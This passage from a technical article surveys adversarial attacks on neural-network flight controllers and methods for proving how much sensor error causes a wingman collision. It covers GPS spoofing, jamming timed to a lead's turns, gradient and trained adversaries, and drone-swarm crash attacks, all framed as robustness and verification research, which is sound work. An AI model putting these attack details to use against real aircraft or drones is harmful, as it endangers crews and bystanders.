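| Observation | $u_i=g(f(x_i+\delta_i))$ | size of $\delta_i$, number of steps | GPS error, a false position signal |
| Command | $x_{i+1}=h(x_i,\,u_i+\eta_i)$ | size of $\eta_i$, number of steps | sticking throttle, malicious software |
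| Aircraft motion | $x_{i+1}=h(x_i,u_i)+w_i$ | size of $w_i$ | gusts, the lead's wake, wrong mass in the simulator |
| Lead's manoeuvres | lead turns at $\omega_i$ and accelerates at $a_i$ | $\lvert\omega_i\rvert\le\omega_{\max}$, $\lvert a_i\rvert\le a_{\max}$ | a sudden turn or braking |
| Data link | $\hat y_i=\hat y_{i-1}$ if $b_i=1$, otherwise $\hat y_i = y_i$ | $\sum_i b_i\le N$ | lost or jammed messages |

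In the last row, $y_i$ is the message sent, $\hat y_i$ is the message the receiver uses, and $b_i=1$ means the message at step $i$ did not get through.

A false position can cause a collision only through the wingman's own commands, because an observation error does not move either aircraft. The error may also reach the wingman from another aircraft. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies small drones that broadcast their GPS positions to each other, so bad GPS can corrupt both a drone's own position and its neighbours'. The paper cites errors of 10 to 60 metres among tall buildings, and field demonstrations in which spoofing (sending false GPS signals) succeeded 5–40% of the time. Sixty metres is 197 feet, more than half of the 350 feet between a correctly placed wingman and a collision.

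Attacks on commands change the network's output before the aircraft carries it out. *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting learned drone controllers, mentions software exploits that overwrite the stored command. If the command is a continuous throttle setting, an attacker can add a small number to it. The rejoin controller chooses among sixteen commands, so an attacker would swap one for another, and the natural limit on the attack is the number of swaps.

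Gusts and wake turbulence physically move the wingman, unlike sensor errors. The Dubins model omits the wake, but a researcher could add it through $w_i$. The lead may also turn sharply without hostile intent or any fault in the wingman's equipment, for example to avoid a bird.

If the network runs on board the wingman, jamming the data link blocks the lead's position reports but doesn't block the wingman's commands. The wingman can extrapolate from the last report, which works well while the lead flies straight. But if the lead is flying at 300 feet per second and starts a turn of 3 degrees per second just after its last report, the extrapolated position is wrong by about 31 feet after two seconds and 195 feet after five. Random jamming would mostly occur during straight flight and do little harm, so an attacker would do better to wait for a turn.

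### What counts as small

An observation has several numbers in it, so its error does too, and a *norm* combines them into one size. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, compared three:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\delta_j^2},\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_1=\textstyle\sum_j|\delta_j|$$

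To make the comparison fair, they allowed sizes of $\epsilon$, $\epsilon\sqrt d$ and $\epsilon d$ respectively, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Each is the size, in its own norm, of an error that shifts every input by $\epsilon$. But these limits allow very different attacks. With eight inputs, all distances, and $\epsilon$ equal to 50 feet, every input can be wrong by up to 50 feet under the first norm. An attacker who changes only one input can shift it by 141 feet under the second norm and by 400 feet under the third. In the video game Pong, Huang and colleagues' attack under the third norm drew a fake ball on the screen.

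Real inputs also mix feet, degrees and feet per second, and engineers usually rescale them before training. If one unit stands for 1,000 feet of distance or 180 degrees of heading, a perturbation limit of 0.05 allows errors of 50 feet and 9 degrees. If one unit of distance stands for 10,000 feet, the same limit allows an error of 500 feet. An engineer who chooses the scaling to make training run smoothly therefore also sets, perhaps without noticing, how large a sensor error the limit allows.

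It is better to give each input its own limit in physical units, $|\delta_j|\le\kappa_j$, as Zongo and colleagues do. They based their position limits on GPS errors measured in cities. Separate limits can still allow impossible combinations of errors. The rejoin region's position is calculated from the lead's position and heading, so a single faulty report would move both together, yet the limits let the lead appear closer while the region appears farther away. A proof that covers such combinations is still valid but stricter than necessary, and a collision that depends on one may never happen with real aircraft.

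Some researchers have set the limit based on the results. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, had no specification of realistic disturbances for their simulated walking robots. They started at 0.001 and raised the limit in steps of 0.0005 until random perturbations caused a failure in every controller for that robot. This is a reasonable way to get failures to study, but it guarantees that the attacks will succeed, so their success is weak evidence that realistic disturbances would make the robot fail. For a simulated F-16, they used the range of starting states that came with the model, including airspeeds from 491 to 545 feet per second.

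### Chance, the worst case and a deliberate attacker

Natural errors rarely line up in the most harmful way. If the worst error pushes each of eight inputs to its limit in a particular direction, and each input's error has an independent random sign at each step, all eight signs would match the worst case about once in 256 steps. They would match it for ten steps in a row about once in $10^{24}$ attempts. Natural errors are not always independent, though, because a miscalibrated sensor can be wrong in the same direction for a whole flight.

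*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found chosen perturbations about ten times as effective as random noise. Xiong and colleagues perturbed the state of a simulated F-16 whose learned controller had to keep it within its flight limits. About 0.01% of 40,000 random perturbations led to a violation. When a search program chose perturbations within the same range, 2.60% of the flights it tried ended in a violation. The program deliberately concentrated on bad cases, so 2.60% is not the probability of an accident.

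A worst-case guarantee is the strongest result. If no error of up to 50 feet can cause a collision, the guarantee holds whether the error comes from chance or from an attacker. But an attacker may be able to cause larger errors. The sensor's data sheet states a limit for natural error, whereas a spoofer is limited mainly by equipment and the risk of detection. A sensible limit to assume for an attacker is therefore the largest error that the aircraft's monitoring would fail to detect.

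An engineer can learn something about random noise from a thousand safe flights with it, but almost nothing about the worst case. If a researcher finds a harmful error, it proves that the controller can fail, but not that the failure is likely or that anyone could cause it. If an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Many attacks in the literature assume an attacker who knows the network's weights and the true position of every aircraft at every step. This is fair for an audit, which should look for weaknesses before a real attacker does, but it is a lot to assume of someone on the ground with a radio transmitter.

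### From single observations to trained adversaries

Huang and colleagues took their method from image recognition. Training computes how a network's error changes with each weight, and the same mathematics shows how its output changes with each input. They defined a loss $J$ that is low when the network strongly favours the action it currently ranks highest. Then they shifted every input by the full limit, in whichever direction increases $J$:

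$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

This is the *fast gradient sign method*. It is fast because it treats the network as linear near the current observation, so it needs only one gradient calculation per step. It doesn't work directly on a controller that always takes the highest-scoring action, because a tiny change in the input usually leaves the chosen action the same, so the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues avoided this by first converting the scores into probabilities, and the sixteen-command rejoin controller would need the same conversion.

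"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" reports attacks on networks that played four Atari games and were trained with three different algorithms. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. But these networks had 28,224 inputs (four images of 84 by 84 pixels), and thousands of tiny changes can add up. A rejoin network has only eight inputs, so errors of a thousandth of the sensor range would probably affect it much less.

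Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. Huang and colleagues also calculated perturbations on one network and applied them to another trained separately on the same game. These attacks were weaker, but in most games they still lowered the score significantly. Someone with a similar simulator could train a stand-in for the wingman's network, calculate perturbations on it, and then try them on the wingman.

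Attacking at every step is conspicuous and often pointless. In Pong, it hardly matters what the paddle does while the ball is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore attacked only when the network strongly favoured one action over another:

$$\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s)\ \ge\ \beta$$

Raising the threshold $\beta$ makes attacks rarer. In five Atari games, this method reduced the score as much as constant attacks did, with a quarter as many attacks. It may work less well on a rejoin. A collision can start with a slight turn many seconds earlier, when the network scores several commands about equally, so the rule would not trigger an attack.

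Lin and colleagues' other method steers the agent toward a target state chosen by the attacker. A model predicts where different sequences of actions would lead, and a planner picks the sequence that ends closest to the target. The attacker perturbs the observation so that the network takes the first action of the plan, then plans again from the resulting state. This lured the agents to the target more than 70% of the time. For a wingman, the target could be any state with less than 150 feet of separation.

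Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) described two attacks that perturb only a few time steps in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, a program considered every short sequence of wrong actions, predicted the state a few steps after each one, and attacked only if the predicted damage passed a threshold. One perturbed step was enough to defeat a simulated racing car, and two were enough in Pong and Breakout. In the second, a trained network chose when to attack, and fewer than five perturbed steps were needed on four simulated robots.

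Sun and colleagues first tried measuring damage by predicted reward, but the predictions became inaccurate further ahead. For the car, they used its distance from the middle of the road and counted any large difference from the unattacked path as damage. If a rejoin used the same rule with separation as the measure, moving the wingman 200 feet farther from the lead would count as much as moving it 200 feet closer, when only a decrease should count.

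*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains the attacker by reinforcement learning instead of using hand-written rules. Once the controller's weights are fixed, the controller and the simulator together form a new environment for the adversary. Its action is the perturbation $\delta_i$, which the program trims to the allowed size, and its reward is $-r_i$, the negative of the controller's reward. An ordinary training algorithm can then learn which errors to introduce, and when, from many simulated runs without access to the controller's weights.

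The tests used four simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. The table shows the average return of controllers without special protection. "Earlier attack" is the strongest previous method in the comparison.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Earlier attack | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
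| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

Random noise barely affected the Ant, but the trained adversary, under the same limit, made it walk backwards. The best such adversary would in theory produce the lowest possible average return, but training only approximates it, so a more damaging attack may exist.

The weakness can also occur without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues also built a small grid world in which the agent used an exact table. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one square still kept the agent away from its goal and drove it repeatedly into a trap. Any controller that relies entirely on its latest observation may have this problem, however well trained it is.

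### When the worst reward is not a collision

An adversary trained on the negated reward is trained only to minimize the return, and the attack on controller A showed that a low return need not involve a collision. The invented reward used earlier adds 0.01 per foot of progress towards the region and subtracts 100 for a collision. If the wingman starts 3,000 feet from the region and the adversary steers it all the way in and into the lead, the return is about 30 − 100 = −70. If the adversary instead sends the wingman 10,000 feet farther away, the return is −100. Two aircraft flying in opposite directions at 300 feet per second each would separate by that distance in about 17 seconds. The adversary would therefore learn to drive the wingman away, and an engineer who checked its flights only for collisions would find none.

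How much this matters depends on the reward. Zongo and colleagues' reward consists mainly of penalties for getting too close, so lowering the reward and endangering the drones are almost the same thing. When the two differ, only the adversary's reward needs to change, for example to 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. Xiong and colleagues' search on the F-16 minimised a safety margin instead of the reward. It used the margin's lowest value over the flight, much as STL does for an "always" requirement.

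An attacker may even want the reward to stay high. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams of agents that had learned to limit a safety cost. They stated the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\ J_C \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon,\quad J_R\ge J_R^{0}-\eta$$

where $J_C$ is the team's expected safety cost, $J_R$ its expected reward, $J_R^0$ the reward without an attack, and $\eta$ the loss of reward that would go unnoticed. On several general benchmarks, their attack raised the safety cost more than existing methods did while the team kept earning its usual reward. An operator who watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong.

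A team can also partly protect itself. For example, a wingman can move aside if a false position makes another drift towards it. Zhu and colleagues therefore choose harmful actions assuming that the unaffected agents respond as well as they can. They also proved an upper limit on the added safety cost. The limit grows with the square of the number of compromised agents but only in proportion to the size of the perturbation, which suggests that corrupting a second wingman's sensors could be worse than doubling the error in the first one's. The real increase may be much smaller than the limit.

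### Attacks on aircraft and formations

In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on safety and on efficiency separately. In their two-dimensional simulation, a controller steered one aircraft to a destination across the paths of others that kept a fixed heading and speed. It chose among nine combinations of turning and changing speed, based on the aircraft's own state, the destination and the three nearest aircraft. One network estimated future safety penalties for each action and another estimated progress towards the destination. With ten routes to cross and no attack, the best version of this controller collided in 2.0% of 500 flights, compared with 11.8% for an ordinary single-network controller with the same inputs.

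Attackers could use the gradient of either the safety network or the progress network. Attacks through the safety network increased collisions and close encounters but hardly changed the time to the destination, so anyone monitoring only arrival times would have missed them. Attacks through the progress network delayed the aircraft and also caused more collisions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the extra time in traffic. Using Lin and colleagues' timing rule, they found that safety attacks on 25% of the steps caused about as many collisions as attacks on every step. They limited the perturbation size to 0.03 in these timing tests but do not convert that value into a distance.

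The timed attacks had a clear effect only on the best controller. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its accurate safety estimates, which the attacker used to choose when and how to strike. If so, the weaker controllers were not necessarily more robust. The attacks may have had no clear effect on them because they relied on poor estimates, and an adversary trained by trial and error, which doesn't use those estimates, might have done better.

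Tiwari, Smolka and colleagues, in *Attacking the V* (2017), studied a formation directly, though without a learned controller. Seven simulated birds flew in a V, and a predictive controller chose their accelerations by looking up to five steps ahead. An attacker moved a few of the birds for 20 steps, up to a maximum distance per step, and the controller then had 20 more steps to restore the V. One attacker chose its moves at random, while the other planned them with the same look-ahead method as the controller. The table gives the share of 2,000 games per setting in which the controller recovered the formation, with distances in the model's own units.

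| Maximum displacement | Random attacker | Planning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| 0.75 | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| 1.00 | 92.3% | 20.0% |

Planning helped the attacker little at the smallest limit but greatly at the largest. Tests with random disturbances can therefore give reassuring results up to the size at which a planned attack usually wins. The choice of target mattered just as much. When the attacker removed two birds instead of moving them, the controller restored the V in 0.8% to 98.6% of games, depending on which two were removed. Limited computation caused some of the failures. When the controller could look ten steps ahead and had more time, its recovery rate in the hardest displacement game rose from 20.0% to 30.8%. The games measured only whether the birds got back into formation and did not check for collisions.

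An attack on one aircraft can also cause another to collide. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes attacks in which one drone receives a false position and drifts off its path without hitting anything. The other drones adjust to it, and one of them crashes. Investigators may not suspect the drone with the false position because it is not involved in the crash. Existing defences often ignore GPS deviations of up to about 10 metres, and would miss such an attack even if they were installed on every drone.

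In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary that can only jam a radio link. During jamming, the machine receives no new commands and keeps applying the last one. The adversary is rewarded for destabilising the machine and penalised for jamming, so it learns to destabilise the machine with as little jamming as it can. They tested it against four controllers, one conventional and three learned, on each of three simulated machines: a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. All twelve combinations failed in every test episode with the adversary, though one of the cart-pole controllers also failed in 31% of episodes without any jamming.

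Simpler jammers were less reliable than the trained adversary. One simple rule was to jam whenever the situation looked likely to get worse in the next moment. Against the quadrotor's conventional controller, it caused a crash in 58% of episodes and needed 2.07 seconds of jamming per crash, compared with 0.76 seconds for the trained adversary. Against two of the quadrotor's learned controllers, however, regular bursts needed only about half as much jamming as the trained adversary to cause a crash. On the pendulum, the trained adversary was more reliable than the simple rule but no faster.

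Haroon and colleagues also derived a minimum number of jammed time steps from the physics of each machine:

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\log G}$$

$V$ measures how far the machine is from balance, $V_0$ is its starting value, and $V_{\text{crit}}$ is its value at the edge of the safe region. $G$ is the most that the deviation from balance can grow in one jammed step. For the pendulum, the formula gives a minimum of 9 jammed steps, but a single block of jamming from the start had to last 30 steps to cause a crash in 95% of episodes. The formula uses a linear approximation of the machine, so the minimum is not strictly guaranteed for the real machine.

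With the conventional controller, unbroken jamming for 1.5 seconds or less crashed the pendulum and the cart-pole in at least 95% of episodes, and 3.2 seconds crashed the quadrotor in 91%. These times do not carry over to a rejoin, because a Dubins aircraft that gets no fresh commands continues its last turn and acceleration. A wingman that overtakes the lead by 50 feet per second covers only 38 feet in 0.76 seconds, about a ninth of its 350-foot margin. Jamming would have to last much longer, or start when the wingman is already close.

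## The smallest sensor error that causes a collision

A successful attack shows that a sensor error of a certain size can cause a collision, but a smaller error might cause one too. Krish and colleagues developed a method that computes the *noise threshold*, the smallest sensor error that can cause a violation from a given starting state, and proves that no smaller error can. They applied it to a learned rejoin controller, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and two standard reinforcement learning exercises.

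To compare errors in different inputs, they divide each error by the range of values that the input can take. The size of a wrong reading is the largest of these fractions, and the noise of a whole flight is the largest size at any step:

$$\Delta(\text{flight})=\max_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty$$
$$\Delta^*(x_0)=\min\{\Delta(\text{flight}) : \text{the flight starts at } x_0 \text{ and violates the specification}\}$$

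Many sequences of errors may end in a collision. Each has a largest error, and the threshold $\Delta^*$ is the smallest of these largest errors. Adding up the errors over the flight would be a poorer measure, because a sensor's accuracy limits the size of each error rather than their sum. A sensor accurate to within 50 feet can be 50 feet off at every step.

### From endless errors to sixteen commands

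A program cannot try every possible sensor error, because there are infinitely many. But an error can affect the flight only by changing the command, and the rejoin controller has just sixteen commands. In a simulator with no randomness, two errors that lead to the same command also lead to the same next state. The program therefore only needs to compute, for each command, the smallest error that would make the network output it. That error is zero for the command the network outputs from an accurate reading, and larger than zero for the other fifteen.

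To find the smallest sensor error that produces a given output, Krish and colleagues use nnenum, a neural-network verifier written by their co-author Stanley Bak. Given a set of inputs and a possible output, nnenum either proves that no input in the set produces that output or returns one that does. Each neuron in these networks passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the whole network is a linear function, and nnenum can calculate exactly where it sends a box of inputs. If a neuron might switch somewhere inside the box, nnenum splits the box and handles the parts separately. Each such neuron can double the number of parts, but in a small box most neurons cannot switch. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), nnenum also uses coarser approximations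 to save time, but can still settle every question eventually.

The verifier checks one box size at a time, so the program uses binary search to find the smallest error that would cause a given action, such as the wingman turning hard left. If the verifier finds an error within 10% of the input range that causes the turn but proves that none within 5% does, the program tries 7.5% next. It stops when it has narrowed the answer to 0.01% of the range, which is a tenth of a foot for the rejoin's position inputs. Starting from the full range, that takes about 14 halvings.

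### The cheapest branch first

The possible flights form a tree. The root is the starting state, and each branch is a command that leads to a new state. At each state it reaches, the search computes the smallest sensor error that would make the controller issue each available command, and adds these branches to a list of those not yet followed. It then follows the branch on the list that requires the smallest error. It stops when it reaches a state that violates the specification.

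Here is an invented tree for a flight of two steps, with only the relevant commands shown.

| First command | Price | Second command | Price | Result | Noise of the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold course | 0% | hold course | 0% | safe | 0% |
| hold course | 0% | hard left | 6% | collision | 6% |
| gentle left | 3% | correct to the right | 0% | safe | 3% |
| gentle left | 3% | hard left | 5% | collision | 5% |
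| hard left | 4% | correct to the right | 0% | safe | 4% |
| hard left | 4% | hard left | 4% | collision | 4% |

The search first follows the branches that require no sensor error to the end of the flight, which is safe. It then tries the gentle left turn, which requires a 3% error. After that turn, the network would correct itself without further error, and the only way to a collision requires a 5% error. The remaining branch with the smallest error is now the hard left, at 4%. A second hard left also requires a 4% error and ends in a collision, so the program returns this flight and a threshold of 4%.

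The flight that began with a 3% error looked better at first but needed a 5% error later. If the program had added up the errors instead, these two flights would have tied at 8%, and the program would have chosen the flight with a single 6% error.

We can prove by contradiction that the search finds the smallest error that causes a collision. Suppose it returned the 4% flight although another colliding flight needed only 3.5%. Every branch of that other flight needs an error of 3.5% or less. Its first branch was on the list from the start, and the search always takes the entry with the smallest error, so it would have followed that branch before any 4% branch. That would have added the second branch to the list, also at 3.5% or less, and so on to the end of the flight. The search would therefore have reached the 3.5% collision first and stopped there.

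By the same reasoning, an unfinished search still gives a certified lower bound on the sensor error needed to cause a collision. Suppose an engineer stops the program just after it has dealt with the 3% branch, and the smallest error needed by any remaining branch is 4%. The program has already examined every flight that needs less than 4% and found no collision, so the lower bound is 4%. The required error can fall along a flight, so the bound is the largest error the search has had to accept so far, even if the latest branch needed less. The published pseudocode returns the error for the last branch it followed. For a flight that needs 5% and then 3%, it would return 3%, so anyone who implements the method has to record the maximum separately.

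In the toy tree, an error of 3% is enough to change a command, but it takes 4% to cause a collision. The first number can never exceed the second if the undisturbed flight is safe, because an error must change a command during that flight to cause a collision. The smallest error that changes any command along the undisturbed flight is therefore a lower bound on the noise threshold. It may be far below the threshold, since a controller can often recover from a wrong command. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains networks to enlarge a certified limit on the error within which they keep choosing the same action at each step. Krish and colleagues instead suggest retraining a controller on its own minimum-noise flights and then computing the threshold again.

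### What the search costs

A flight of ten steps with sixteen possible commands at each has about a trillion possible paths. The search skips most of them, but it has to examine every path that sensor errors below the threshold can produce. If such errors could produce three different commands at every step, a ten-step search would have to find the smallest error that produces each command at up to about 30,000 states. Each state has fifteen of these errors to find, and each takes 14 halvings, so the search would call the verifier about six million times. Krish and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when the number of paths is not too large.

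A faster verifier would help, and the method works with any verifier that can perform the same check. Krish submitted the rejoin, cart-pole and lunar-lander networks to the 2022 competition as a public test. Each verifier had to determine whether bounded sensor noise could change the command at a single step. The top three tools overall ran on graphics processors, while nnenum, which came fourth, ran on CPUs.

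The proof also depends on the verifier being correct. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* counts 41 incorrect results from one tool, which often reported that a property held when other tools could produce a counterexample. It lists none for nnenum. A collision that the search finds is easier to trust, because anyone can replay it in the simulator. The claim that no smaller error causes one depends on the verifier having been right every time it ruled out a collision.

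Finding the nearest reading that changes a command takes much less computation than mapping all such readings. *PREMAP* attempted part of that mapping on the competition's rejoin network, by looking for the inputs that make it choose one pair of settings, the first rudder setting and the first throttle setting, at a single step. The program took three to ten minutes to cover about three quarters of these inputs with 211 to 677 regions in which the network provably makes that choice. The time and the number of regions depended on how wide a range of one velocity input it considered.

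### What it takes to make the wingman collide

For the rejoin, Krish and colleagues placed the wingman at 16 points along the rear half of a circle around the lead, 500 feet away, and ran one search from each. From the most vulnerable point, the threshold was 7.2% of the input range. (Their text also gives 7.1%. Both figures come from 71.55 feet on a scale of 1,000 feet.)

The errors affected four of the eight inputs: the two coordinates of the lead's position relative to the wingman and the two coordinates of the rejoin region's position. One of the lead's coordinates was never off by more than 58.85 feet, and the other three coordinates were off by as much as 71.55 feet. With both coordinates at their limits, the lead would appear about 93 feet from its true position and the region about 101 feet from its true position. The velocity inputs stayed accurate, and adding errors to them could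 only lower the threshold.

The paper also lists the eight inputs at this starting point, which determine its geometry. The lead is 500 feet straight ahead of the wingman and crossing its path on a course 79 degrees away from the wingman's own, which puts the wingman almost directly to the lead's side. Both fly at 300 feet per second. If neither turned or changed speed, they would come no closer than about 390 feet, so the collision depends on the network's later commands.

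Starting points behind the lead were the most robust. Krish and colleagues think this is because a wingman in a tail chase can avoid a collision without turning sharply. This fits the Dubins model, in which a wingman directly behind the lead and at the same speed isn't closing on it. The thresholds to the left and right of the tail were asymmetric. This may be partly due to the trained network, but the task may also contribute, since the assigned point in the listed starting state lies to one side of the lead's tail.

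Most of the collisions required sensor errors at more than 75% of the steps in the flight. The largest error often came at the start, when the wingman was still at a safe distance. In the cart-pole and collision-avoidance tests, it tended to come near the end. None of the minimum-noise violations in the four systems resulted from an error at a single step.

Given this pattern, a single position reading that is off by 72 feet is unlikely to cause a collision, whereas a spoofer, or perhaps a miscalibrated sensor, could sustain the error. But the search chooses a new error at every step, so a fixed offset of 72 feet might do no harm. The smallest fixed offset that causes a collision is at least as large as the computed threshold and could be much larger.

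### "Under 1%", and smaller than the aircraft

The study's abstract mentions unsafe trajectories from deviations under 1% of the sensor range. This is true of two of the four systems, but not of the rejoin.

| System | Least noise found | In physical units |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.1% | |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 0.6% | 385 feet of distance, 2.3 degrees of angle |
| Cart-pole | 1.6% | |
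| Aircraft rejoin | 7.2% | up to 71.55 feet |

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Krish and colleagues tested neural networks that other researchers had trained to imitate its large lookup table and choose among five turn advisories. To find the smallest sensor error that causes a collision, they built a search tree backward in time from a collision. Each branch led to a state one step earlier, and they weighted it by the sensor error that would make the network give the advisory leading toward the collision. The search ended when it reached a state from which the network would have advised "clear of conflict" twice in a row. Searching backward made sense because there are far more possible starting states than collision states. It also removed the need to limit the length of the flight.

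The rejoin controller looks more than ten times as robust as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks when sensor error is measured as a percentage of the input range. The ACAS Xu networks are more robust when the error is measured in feet, because their distance input runs up to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), while the rejoin controller's position inputs run only to 1,000 feet.

Even the distance error of 385 feet is a poor summary of the ACAS Xu result. Krish and colleagues repeated the search with errors in only some of the inputs:

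| Inputs with errors | Least noise | In physical units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | above 10% | more than 6,000 feet |
| Relative heading only | 2.25% | 8.1 degrees |
| Angle to the other aircraft only | 1.38% | 5.0 degrees |
| Angle and relative heading | 0.85% | 3.1 degrees each |
| All three | 0.63% | 385 feet and 2.3 degrees |

ACAS Xu tolerates huge errors in distance but not small ones in angle. When the other aircraft is 30,000 feet away, an angle error of 2.3 degrees shifts its apparent position sideways by about 1,200 feet. Engineers can use a breakdown like this to decide which sensor to protect first. It would be useful for the rejoin too, but Krish and colleagues did it only for ACAS Xu.

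The paper equates the rejoin result to less than 100 feet of uncertainty in position and describes this as smaller than the length of the aircraft. That is wrong for a fighter, because an F-16 is about 49 feet long and an F-15 about 64, so an error of 71.55 feet is longer than either. The comparison would hold only for an aircraft closer in size to an airliner.

The threshold is about 70 feet (22 metres), a fifth of the 350 feet that separate a correctly placed wingman from a collision. An unnoticed quarter-second delay in the lead's radio messages would cause a position error of about this size. The threshold is also within the range of GPS errors that Zongo and colleagues cite for cities. A fighter with working GPS would normally have much smaller errors, so chance errors of this size should be rare, but someone sending false signals could plausibly cause them.

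### How close the best attacks come

Researchers can also use the exact threshold to grade attacks. Krish and colleagues ran three published attacks, with steadily larger limits, on 50 cart-pole trials for which they had already found a failure at 1.6% noise.

| Attack | First success | Success in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Planned critical steps (Sun and colleagues) | 13.2% | 18.5% |
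| Timed by the network's preference (Lin and colleagues) | 14.7% | 23.9% |

An engineer with only the second or third attack might have tested the controller at 10%, seen no failures, and concluded that it was safe at that level. But the controller could fail at less than a sixth of that level.

The comparison is a little unfair to the two weaker attacks, which were designed to minimize the number of disturbed steps rather than the size of each disturbance. They needed to disturb about 8 of the 15 steps, while the trained adversary disturbed every step. But the tree search did better than both weaker attacks on this measure too, finding some failures that needed errors at only 6 steps.

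The trained adversary did very well on cart-pole, and it scales to problems far too large for a tree search. But cart-pole is an easy case, so this result is not a good reason to skip the proof. The controller has four inputs and two commands, the runs lasted 15 steps, and the reward closely matches the safety property, which may not be true in a rejoin. Krish and colleagues did not run the attacks on the rejoin controller, so nobody knows how close to 7.2% an attack would get.

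### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem applies to one starting state at a time. The 16 starting points in the rejoin test are about 98 feet apart along the circle, and the searches prove nothing about the points between them or about other headings and speeds. The lowest threshold over all starting states could therefore be below 7.2%.

Krish and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to choose starting states more efficiently. It fits a smooth statistical model to the thresholds already computed and uses it to pick the next state. They tested it on ACAS Xu, where a grid of collision states had given a minimum threshold of 0.63%. The method got close to this after about 110 searches, compared with more than 200 for random sampling, but it settled on 0.65% and did not consistently find the exact minimum. The grid's true minimum was in a region where the threshold jumps abruptly from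 one state to the next, and a smooth model can miss such places. If rejoin thresholds also jump, a dangerous starting state could lie between two that look safe. A guarantee for every starting state would need a proof about whole sets of states, which Krish and colleagues suggest may be possible when the equations of motion are known.

The threshold also depends on the length of the simulated flight. Extending a flight can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged, since every collision within 15 steps is also a collision within 30. A forward search needs a step limit because a good controller with accurate sensors may never collide, and the search could otherwise continue forever. The paper limits cart-pole runs to 15 steps but does not give the limit it used for the rejoin. The result therefore means that no error below 7.2% causes a collision from these starting points *within the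 simulated time*. The time limit matters more for the rejoin than for the cart-pole, because a wingman can drift towards the lead slowly, while a pole falls quickly.

The guarantee also applies only to the simulator, which uses a Dubins model with no gusts, no wake and one fixed path for the lead. In that model, a command given from the same state always has the same result. In real flight the result can vary, and a gust combined with a 5% sensor error might cause a collision that neither would cause alone. The search cannot simply add gusts, because a command could then lead to many next states, and the tree would no longer have a finite number of branches.

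One of the simplifications may make the result too pessimistic. In SafeRL, a false report of the lead's position alone would shift the rejoin region by the same amount, but the search allowed the two errors to differ, and they did. At the step where the region's first coordinate was off by 71.55 feet, the lead's was off by at most 58.85 feet, a combination that a single false position report could not have caused. If the search had linked the two errors, the threshold from that starting point would have been at least as high, and perhaps considerably higher.

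### Controllers with continuous commands

Krish and colleagues applied the disturbed observations from their searches to a continuous controller to test whether the result carries over to the original task, which has continuous throttle and rudder. The separation came close to the 150-foot limit, but no flight ended in a collision.

That is only mild evidence that the continuous controller is safer, because the search had tailored those errors to a different network, one step at a time, along a path that the continuous controller did not follow. A search aimed at the continuous controller might find a collision at 7%, or at 3%. The test does establish that 7.2% is a property of one sixteen-command network, so engineers should not quote it for learned rejoin controllers in general.

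Krish and colleagues expect that finer settings would make the two controllers behave more alike but lengthen the search. With ten settings each for rudder and throttle, there would be 100 commands, and the number of ten-step paths would rise from about $10^{12}$ to $10^{20}$.

No one appears to have extended the tree search to truly continuous commands. The search depends on many different errors having the same effect, but with continuous commands almost every error has a different effect. To verify such controllers, researchers usually track sets of states instead of single states. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) first bounds the commands that the network could give from the current set of states, then bounds the states that the system could reach while holding any of those commands until the next decision. Repeating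 these steps produces a tube that contains every possible flight.

In principle, an engineer could turn this into a noise threshold by adding the sensor error to the set of states the network sees, then searching for the largest error at which the tube stays clear of the lead. Because the tube also contains flights that cannot happen, the result would be only a lower bound on the threshold. The search also wouldn't produce a colliding flight to replay.

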